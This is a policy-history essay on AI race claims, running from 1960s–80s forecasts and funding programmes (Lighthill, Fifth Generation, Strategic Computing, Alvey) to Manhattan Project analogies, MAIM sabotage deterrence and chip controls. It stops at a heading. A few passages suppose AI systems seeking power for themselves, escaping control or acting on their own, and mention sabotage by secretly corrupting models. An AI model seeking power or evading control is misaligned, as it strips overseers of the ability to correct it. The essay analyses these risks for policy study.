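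Simon also put a date on human-level AI, writing in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a page in an online log of such forecasts, lists the prediction as wrong, and nobody disputes that. Open Philanthropy (2016) thinks such over-optimism was widespread in the field's early years.

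The source for the best-known forecast of the period is less reliable. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation. Darrach was not a careful reporter. He gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and wrote that he and the robot were thinking the same thing. But he also asked other AI researchers about the forecast, and many thought it somewhat wishful and gave 15 years instead. If he reported them correctly, the more cautious researchers expected human-level AI in about 1985, the same year Simon had predicted.

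The article also contains an early example of framing AI as a race. Minsky reportedly said that people couldn't just unplug a machine that got out of hand because the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have America at their mercy if it switched its machines off.

### The cuts of the 1970s

In Britain, these predictions were later used against the field. The Science Research Council paid for most university science, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to help him decide on requests for AI money. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on automation and computer models of the brain, but thought attempts to build general-purpose robots had disappointed. Programs that could handle toy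 problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, but he advised readers to compare the field's earlier predictions with its results.

The council published the survey as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, with comments from four other scientists. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out AI researchers' main work, which he described as studying how to solve problems in general, whether or not brains solve them the same way. British support for AI still shrank. The survey very probably influenced the council's funding decisions, since the council had asked for it in order to make them, though Flowers may have had doubts before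 he commissioned it.

The American cuts had more to do with the Vietnam War. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency commissioned and then stopped funding, begins with the Mansfield amendment of 1970, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research with no direct military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept following it in practice. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the name of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, making it DARPA, to remind the agency that it worked for the Defense Department.

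George Heilmeier, who took over DARPA in 1975, demanded milestones and practical results from every project. When a group of AI researchers told him to give the money to good people and ask no questions, he called that irresponsible. He cut speech research drastically after it missed its targets. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the budget of DARPA's computing office at the start of the decade to about 40 per cent under Heilmeier. AI's failures counted against it mainly because the war had made funders much stricter.

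### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992. The four earlier generations of computers differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but the fifth would differ in what it did. *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that carried out the work, describes the fifth generation's central function as logical inference from stores of knowledge.

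To do this, ICOT adopted logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine deduces the answer. Given the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and a rule about places inside other places, the machine can deduce that Kyoto is in Asia. Useful deductions take an enormous number of such steps, so ICOT also planned to divide the work among many processors running at once (parallel processing). Japan hoped these computers would, among other things, translate between languages.

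Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. It was not secret. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, mentions a British visit to ICOT, the institute that ran the project, and a return visit that October by members of its management committee. The American government paid for a researcher to spend a year in Japan on a visitors' scheme it ran with ICOT, and the resulting *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) gives an "insider's view".

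The announcement frightened people because Japan had recently overtaken the United States in memory chips, in about ten years. Many Americans saw no reason Japan couldn't do the same in AI.

### Selling Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn had wanted more money for computer research well before the Japanese announcement, and he made a bigger budget his condition for taking over DARPA's computing office in 1979. In the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plans, he suggested a major new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. In a written proposal of September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan as the reason for spending so much.

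The following year Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford whose work DARPA had long funded, published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck. They warned that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in America. Computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as Chicken Little, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staffer on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended that he spend substantially more.

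Cooper didn't believe in the threat. He and Kahn had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Others did believe in it. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, was so alarmed that he wrote to the presidents of computer companies, and Cooper's boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was worried too.

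Cooper gave that account about ten years later, and he may have enjoyed presenting himself as a clever salesman. Battista's remarks are better evidence, because he made them at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They show that people with influence over the budget had heard the claim about Japan and that at least one of them wanted to spend more because of it. The Japanese project made Congress much easier to persuade, but it probably didn't create the American programme, since President Reagan was rapidly increasing defence spending and Kahn would have asked for the money anyway.

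On 8 December 1983, Reagan signed the bill that funded Strategic Computing. DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, starting with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. The plan's goals came from an argument between Kahn and Cooper. Kahn wanted to fund chips, parallel computers and AI software and see what became possible, while Cooper wanted products that generals and members of Congress could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper with understanding that DARPA needed this kind of pitch to get a bigger computing budget. The plan therefore promised a vehicle that drove itself, an automated assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help run an aircraft-carrier group.

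Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped build America's computerised air defences, thought AI less ready than DARPA claimed. Both sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the technology's military uses. Brooks feared that the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems they couldn't yet solve. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Its report was favourable, and their dissent appeared deep inside it. As with the missile gap, insiders' doubts had little effect.

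### Britain's Alvey programme

Britain's programme was a more direct response to the Japanese announcement. Foreign governments had sent delegations to the conference where Japan presented its plans. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the visitors concluded that Japan might come to lead the world in computer products and that its government had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research. The European Commission responded with a joint research programme called ESPRIT. The British government asked a committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom to work out how the country should respond.

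Alvey's committee reported in 1982. In February 1983, the minister Kenneth Baker told MPs that it had proposed an investment of £350 million by government and industry (Hansard, 1983). The programme started later that year and was to last five years, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from companies, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). It paid for work on chips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces and AI, which it called "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

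The evidence that Japan influenced this decision is strong. Georghiou (2018), who helped write the official evaluation, says in *To every thing there is a season* that the government conceived Alvey as a response to Japanese strength in computer science. In a Lords debate (Hansard, 1984), a speaker said the launch of Japan's project had marked "a new epoch" in information technology. Alvey also resembled what the delegations had admired in Japan, since it got competing companies to do research together with government backing. The programme was an odd choice for Margaret Thatcher's government. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, sets out to explain why ministers who preached that the state should withdraw from the market put public money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries.

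Fear of Japan was only part of the reason Britain acted. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* blames the country's slow start on battles between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers. It credits the committee's report with ending the deadlock.

### What the programmes delivered

Strategic Computing cost almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had helped to justify it. Roland and Shiman judge that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its results varied a good deal from one goal to another:

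| Goal in DARPA's 1983 plan | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| Vehicle that drives itself | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University kept developing a related research vehicle |
| Automated assistant for combat pilots | DARPA cancelled it after getting some useful components |
| Battle management for a carrier group | The Navy got two working systems for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Researchers met or exceeded the goals |
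| Computer vision | No program could reliably work out what a camera was looking at |
| Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts | They worked for particular tasks, but nobody managed to build a general one |
| Parallel computers with about 1,000 processors | Companies sold highly parallel machines, which proved very hard to program |

The failure with expert systems did the most damage. Kahn had imagined a single program that could reason about any subject once it was given the facts. Such a program had to combine several methods, including chains of logical steps and reasoning under uncertainty. Researchers could not get these methods to work together in a general form, so they had to write a separate program for each task. The fast new computers therefore had no general AI software to run, and DARPA gradually turned to computing speed as a goal in itself.

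Parallel computing was the most visible success. Many experts had doubted that machines with large numbers of processors had a future, and DARPA's funding helped to prove them wrong. But DARPA favoured particular suppliers. Congress's auditors complained in 1993 that the agency had emphasised hardware too much and had bought no major new machines from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines, a start-up the agency had backed. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year.

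The programme's most valuable software may have been DART, a tool for planning military logistics that wasn't among the three headline applications of 1983. It helped the United States in the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that this alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI, but they give no calculation and qualify the claim with "is said to have". The claim shows that the military was pleased with DART, but not how much the software was worth.

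Japan's ICOT announced that it had completed its prototype computer after ten years of work. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, dated 4 June, praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software. The next day the *New York Times* ran an article under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Both verdicts are fair, because the engineers had built what they set out to build, but the project had not given Japan the lead in computing that other governments feared. Watkins, who draws on the *Times* article, says one lasting benefit was that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

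Alvey also had mixed results. The Scientist calls it a model for cooperation between government, universities and industry, and says it was praised for attracting top scientists back to Britain. But it did not achieve its aim of saving the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

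### How far the precedent applies

Roland and Shiman find that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the ten years of Strategic Computing. They give the programme some of the credit, along with Microsoft, the chip makers and even the entertainment industry. But they also note that some of the programme's own supporters thought Japan had already chosen the wrong approach before the United States responded. American spending can't have caused that mistake, so the threat of Japanese dominance in AI would probably have faded anyway.

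The case for the spending rests on its lasting benefits. Roland and Shiman rate support for university researchers among the programme's clearest successes. DARPA gave them computers and access to a service it had set up earlier, which made chips to their designs. Some of this might have happened without a state programme. A later version of Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, for example, used a commercial laptop on the road that owed nothing to Strategic Computing. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, concludes that it was too early for many of the goals, perhaps because of bottlenecks that no amount of money could have removed. The benefits were real, but they don't show that exaggerating the Japanese threat was a good way to get them.

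The programme is also relevant to proposals for a crash programme in AI today. Cooper had earlier directed NASA's Goddard Spaceflight Center, and Kahn thought Cooper was trying to run research like the Apollo moon landings. Kahn compared his own work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could hardly have described the American West before they had crossed it. Roland and Shiman mostly side with Kahn. They argue that managers can plan a project like Apollo when all the parts exist or are within reach, but that nobody can schedule the invention of parts that don't exist yet.

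That objection is weaker now because AI systems already work. In 1983 Congress was paying for a plan, and members had no machine they could try. Today anyone can test systems that hold conversations, translate between languages and write software. The failures of the 1980s don't prove that current forecasts are wrong, and the accuracy of today's executives has to be judged from their own past predictions.

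Private companies also now pay for most AI development. The American government paid for about two-thirds of the country's computer research in the 1950s, but only about 15 per cent by 1979. A government that ignored every warning about a rival would therefore not stop the work, whereas in 1973 the Science Research Council could stop work by refusing to fund it. Claims about rivals matter more today for other decisions, such as how strictly to regulate the companies and whether to allow chip sales abroad.

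No one in Washington seems to have checked afterwards whether the warnings about Japan had been right. DARPA let Strategic Computing end quietly on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked for a full account of it. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review whenever it pays for a programme on this scale.

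## Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

DARPA's billion-dollar programme was small compared with what some people now propose for AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had the Manhattan Project in mind, and expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He called this mainly a forecast, but he also thought it the only sane option. Harris and Harris (2025) then spent a year working out how such a project could succeed. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers.

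### The argument for a crash programme

Between them, these works make an argument with four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give the first state to control it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China is trying to build it, or soon will be.
3. A concentrated state effort would get there sooner than private companies working separately.
4. The state could keep its lead secret and use it to make superintelligence safe.

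The advantage would be primarily military. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. In *the free world must prevail*, his chapter on rivalry with China, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with far more advanced weapons won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead might prevail even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

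In 2024 he thought the Chinese government had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, but that once it did, it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, an earlier AI chip, and had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI lab changed his mind about AI. He came to think that companies could not keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would not slow down when safety required it. He argues that a single project with a two-year lead could use six months of it to check that its systems were under control, which would be impossible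 with a two-month lead.

Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may not arrive soon, but secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. A government that waited for proof would have to start with whatever hardware it had, including parts made in China. Someone who thought superintelligence had only a modest chance of arriving this decade could still think early preparation worth paying for.

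### Would the leader dominate?

The Gulf War example depends on a lead in research soon becoming a lead in weapons. The coalition had spent years building its equipment and training soldiers to use it. A state with superintelligence might have brilliant designs within months but still need factories to build them. Aschenbrenner replies that robots could build the factories quickly, and that hacking tools able to shut down an enemy's forces would not need factories.

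Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give three reasons to doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. Progress may stay gradual, as it did between 2022 and 2025, when by their estimate China was about six months behind. A rival might steal the finished model. Nuclear states could protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. A reader commented on the essay that the length of a lead matters less than the gap in ability it produces. If AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enough, a lead of a few months could produce an enormous gap in ability.

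Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon". Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that national power depends on how widely a country spreads such technology through its economy. If they are right, the first country to build AGI could still fall behind one that used it better. Aschenbrenner accepts that AI has civilian uses but points out that nuclear technology did too, and that the government built the bomb first and left civilian power for later.

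The disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If AI dramatically speeds up AI research, a country six months behind might never catch up, and the nuclear comparison is reasonable. Otherwise, electricity is the better comparison. British scientists had calculated by 1941 roughly how much uranium an atomic bomb needed, but nobody has a comparable calculation of how large a lead in AI a country would need to dominate its rivals. Anyone who proposes a crash programme to gain such a lead is therefore relying on a forecast.

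### Is there a rival, and would a project create one?

Harris and Harris say the race has already begun. Their evidence includes a Chinese plan, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. That is about $137 billion at market exchange rates, or $275 billion by their adjustment for Chinese prices. The sum shows that China takes AI seriously, but a government that only wanted cheap cloud computing for its factories would also build data centres. The plan is therefore weak evidence of a race, the kind Collier would call a "straw in the wind".

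A national project could itself create the missing rival. Chessen and Martell warn that it might provoke the militarised race that the United States wants to avoid, and that America might lose it. Training large models takes huge amounts of power and construction, and China is good at both. They cite its plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. "The Manhattan Trap", by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to study such a race. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the paper concludes that an AI race would be more dangerous than the nuclear race, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of AI and damage to democracy at home.

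The crash-programme argument is especially open to this objection. The more convincing the evidence that superintelligence would let America dominate, the more reason China has to build its own or to stop the American project. Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning against treaties. He thinks two governments that understood the stakes would each be too afraid of the other to keep an agreement. But each would also be too afraid to let the other finish first, so his argument counts against expecting a peaceful victory too.

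Chessen and Martell propose instead a public, civilian programme like the Apollo moon landings, with money for safety research, education and energy. But Apollo was also part of a race. Hatz describes a study by Joslyn Barnhart that uses the space race to show how prestige drives rivalry over technology, and suggests a parallel with America and China. However, a country can survive losing a race for prestige, which makes it less likely to sabotage the winner.

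### Speed, secrecy and safety

Advocates of a state-run project offer the least support for their claim that it would reach AGI sooner. Aschenbrenner wants the government to bring together the best scientists and every available chip. That would probably help, as would the power to override delays in building power stations, but most of his case for state control concerns security and command. In 1942 only a government would pay for a bomb. But by Chessen and Martell's figures, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, or $100 billion today, and AI companies already spend more than that.

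Security measures would also slow a state project. Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred researchers moving to a guarded site, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The highest security standard that Harris and Harris discuss requires completely isolated networks and repeated inspections of every device. They regard the many Chinese nationals at American labs as a security risk, but a project that excluded them would lose some of its best people. Harris and Harris accept that a project has to balance security against speed.

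So far the government has not tried. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026. Most of the technical ones he examined had come true or were on track, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. His verdict is provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

Harris and Harris's own evidence suggests that secrecy would be very hard to achieve. They think China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, and they quote a researcher's joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. Much of this evidence is anonymous or redacted, so outsiders can't check whether China has penetrated every lab. The public cases they cite, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, show that spies have had some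 success.

Theft matters even more for AI than it did for the bomb. Soviet spies quickly got American ideas, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and plants. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a file, so a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once.

The data centres are also easy to damage. Former special forces soldiers who inspected one told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site, and its head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of one type of server-monitoring chip, which an attacker could use to take over servers. Harris and Harris conclude that the government should start fixing these weaknesses immediately. The same facts suggest that a national project would be vulnerable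 for years after it began, when rivals had most reason to attack it.

A lead wouldn't guarantee safety either. In a modelling study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues find, as Aschenbrenner argues, that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. But they also find that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would manage the risks well, only that competing start-ups would do worse. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case building it first would be no advantage.

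### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they don't believe a rival would allow it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was the head of Scale AI and had told Congress that China was outspending America. They draw their own nuclear comparison from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from attacking because the other would have retaliated with devastating force, a situation known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

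When one state tries to dominate the others, for example by setting thousands of AI systems to improve AI without human help, its rivals find out through spies or by watching its data centres. They have reason to stop the attempt whether or not it would work, since success would leave them at that state's mercy and failure might release an AI that nobody controls. They start with small acts of sabotage and go further if those fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this kind of escalation, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. Once every government expects this response, none makes the attempt.

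MAIM differs from MAD mainly in timing. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks first to prevent a rival's success. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the conditions for this already exist but that governments would have to maintain them. They want states to tell each other which projects they would treat as a threat, keep their means of sabotage ready, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would not kill civilians. They also want states to watch each other closely enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Harris and Harris want roughly the opposite, which is to make data centres much harder to attack.

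Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and found each missing or doubtful. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival would struggle to say which one justified an attack. A defender of MAIM replied under their essay that fully automated AI research would be a clear enough line, and that it would take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But that automation is arriving gradually. Employees of leading labs told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI was already writing as much as half of their code.

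Sabotage might also fail, because the owner could rebuild or move the work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage might not be believable either. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data centre would have to decide whether to risk nuclear retaliation to stop a project that might fail anyway.

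Another difficulty is seeing what a rival is doing. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model, R1, that had cost much less than its American equivalents. A government could miss a breakthrough of that kind, or attack by mistake after seeing a rival stockpile chips for ordinary cloud computing. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to.

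*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more hopeful because governments could get better at monitoring and sabotaging rivals' projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would last. As chips and algorithms improved, a dangerous project would need less equipment and be easier to hide. Deterrence also works only if leaders already believe in it, so a leader who had never heard of MAIM would not be deterred. If deterrence did last for several years, states might build AI systems designed to favour their own side and police their rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

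Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that don't rely on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also borrow from the Cold War, but from the measures that made each side better able to survive an attack. They propose making America's AI industry resilient enough that neither side has to rush. Replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that building superintelligence causes the tension, and that it would exist without MAIM.

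The critics argue persuasively that MAIM would be much less stable than MAD, but this does not help the case for a crash programme. Even without stable deterrence, a state might sabotage a rival's project out of fear or by mistake, and a huge national project openly aimed at winning would be an obvious target.

### Inspectors, treaties and chips

Many people who reject both a crash programme and threats of sabotage still take nuclear-age institutions as a model. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

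The IAEA can monitor nuclear programmes because a bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium. These materials are hard to make, give off radiation and can be weighed, so inspectors can compare what a plant should have with what it does have. An AI model contains no such material, and anyone with access to its files can copy it, so inspectors could not track copies by weighing them. They could test what a model does, but only if they knew it existed.

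Hatz reports several other objections to an IAEA for AI. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI changes faster than international bodies do, and private companies build most of it. Governments also agreed about the danger of atomic bombs after Hiroshima, but they don't yet agree about the danger of AI. But Hatz also cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in time. An agency could therefore count hardware much as the IAEA counts uranium, but it would know less about what the hardware was doing.

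Treaties have depended on states' interests as much as on inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most states to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan had failed when only the United States had the bomb. The United States and China may come to share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the two countries will agree to much until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

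Some proposals for AI include a counterpart to the nuclear treaty's offer of civilian technology. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential equipment from states that refused to join. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a version of the non-proliferation treaty that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, with similar sharing of benefits. People have long criticised the nuclear treaty because a small club of states makes rules for everyone else, and both proposals have the same weakness.

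Arms-control treaties are harder to copy for AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered weapons that inspectors could recognise and count, whereas the same AI model can write a company's software and help plan a military operation. Scharre and Lamberth therefore propose limiting only specific, well-defined military uses that states want to limit and can check. Sharing safety technology is also difficult. Ding found that helping another country secure its nuclear weapons took more trust as the technology became more complex, because each side risked revealing secrets, and advanced AI is more complex still.

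Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are physical objects, large AI projects need vast numbers of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. In a study reviewed by Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives governments more control over hardware than they could have over data or algorithms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw the same parallel, and several proposals for international control depend on it.

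The comparison fails in at least three ways. Sastry and colleagues point out that hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. Once someone releases a trained model, a country that lacked the chips to train it can still run it, and nuclear weapons don't spread this way. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a given task needs, while physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs. DeepSeek's R1 shows how large that reduction can be. A limit on chips that works today may therefore be too loose in a few years.

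A government that expects chip restrictions to stop a rival completely may make the same mistake as General Groves. He expected a long American monopoly on nuclear weapons partly because he controlled almost all the known uranium, but the Soviet Union then mined its own. Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip, offered between a third and a half of the performance per dollar of its Nvidia equivalent. Restrictions can still make a rival's progress slower and more expensive.

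### What the comparison is good for

The most systematic study of the question is Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover four problems: how governments handle a technology in its early years, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Those on domestic safety rules are the newest and most optimistic. Their proposals include requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before using it, as operators of nuclear plants must, and assigning legal liability for a catastrophe in advance.

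Her main finding is that scholars can use the comparison well even where AI and nuclear weapons are not much alike. It gives them precise terms for discussing deterrence and stability. Scholars can also use it to anticipate what is likely to fail, in which case they learn from the differences, as with the IAEA. It also makes ambitious ideas, such as international control, easier to raise.

She is probably right about scholars, but her review can't show that the comparison helps politicians. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in detail. Most of the writers she reviewed explain at length how AI differs from nuclear weapons. A minister who hears "Manhattan Project" in a speech gets the comparison without that explanation.

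Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. In her September 2026 article, she says that people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who is in command, how safety works, and what it means to frame AI as a Manhattan Project. She wants the American government to have the space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a race would take that space and time away.

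She thinks the comparison between presidents and the heads of AI companies is partly useful, because giving one person so much power is dangerous in both cases. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. But a launch does its damage directly and within the hour, while a released model does it later, through the people who misuse it, and there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

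State control of nuclear weapons gave the president alone the power to use them. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants the state to take over AI so that no chief executive has "the nuclear button". A national project might put AI under elected leaders, courts and Congress, which would be an advantage over a company board, but the nuclear precedent suggests that one person could still make the final decision.

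The two technologies differ most in safety. As Wildeford and Delaney note, nuclear weapons do nothing until someone launches them, so a state can keep them for decades and hope never to use them. An advanced AI system may act by itself, and its owner benefits only by using it. *Today’s AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It suggests a comparison with nuclear winter, the slower and less direct harm that would follow a nuclear war, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

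Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than they seem to, because a comparison can help a careful researcher and mislead a hurried politician. Its value depends on which feature of nuclear weapons a policy relies on:

| Feature | How AI compares | Policy it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Alike in that experts fear catastrophe from both, but AI has had no Hiroshima | International limits |
| A single, testable goal | Different: AI has many uses and no equivalent of the Trinity test | Crash programme |
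| Who builds it | Different: private companies lead, where the state once had a monopoly | State project or regulation |
| What a thief gains | Different: a stolen model works at once on enough chips, while stolen bomb designs still need factories | Security at AI labs |
| A clear sign of attack | Different: AI advances gradually and partly out of sight | Deterrence by sabotage |
| A scarce physical ingredient | Partly alike: few companies make the best chips, but chips are harder to detect and do more each year | Export controls and inspections |
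| Civilian and military uses | Alike in having both, but one AI model can serve for either | Arms-control treaties |
| Power in one person's hands | Alike, for presidents and for company heads | Checks on launches and releases |
| Behaviour when left alone | Different: a bomb does nothing, while an AI system may act | Safety testing before use |

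## Race claims and American policy up to the end of the Biden administration

Silicon Valley executives were comparing AI work to the Manhattan Project years before anyone put the idea to Congress, and their first rival was Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

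Altman borrowed one feature of the wartime project, the gathering of talent. He hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers and pay them as a start-up would, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. Under his plan, the government would only regulate, and he promised to support regulation "aggressively". Seven months later he, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. There is good evidence that the email influenced this decision, because it came first, Musk plainly read it, and the new organisation closely matched its proposal. But the decision was private, and no government had any part in it.

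### The 2017 briefings

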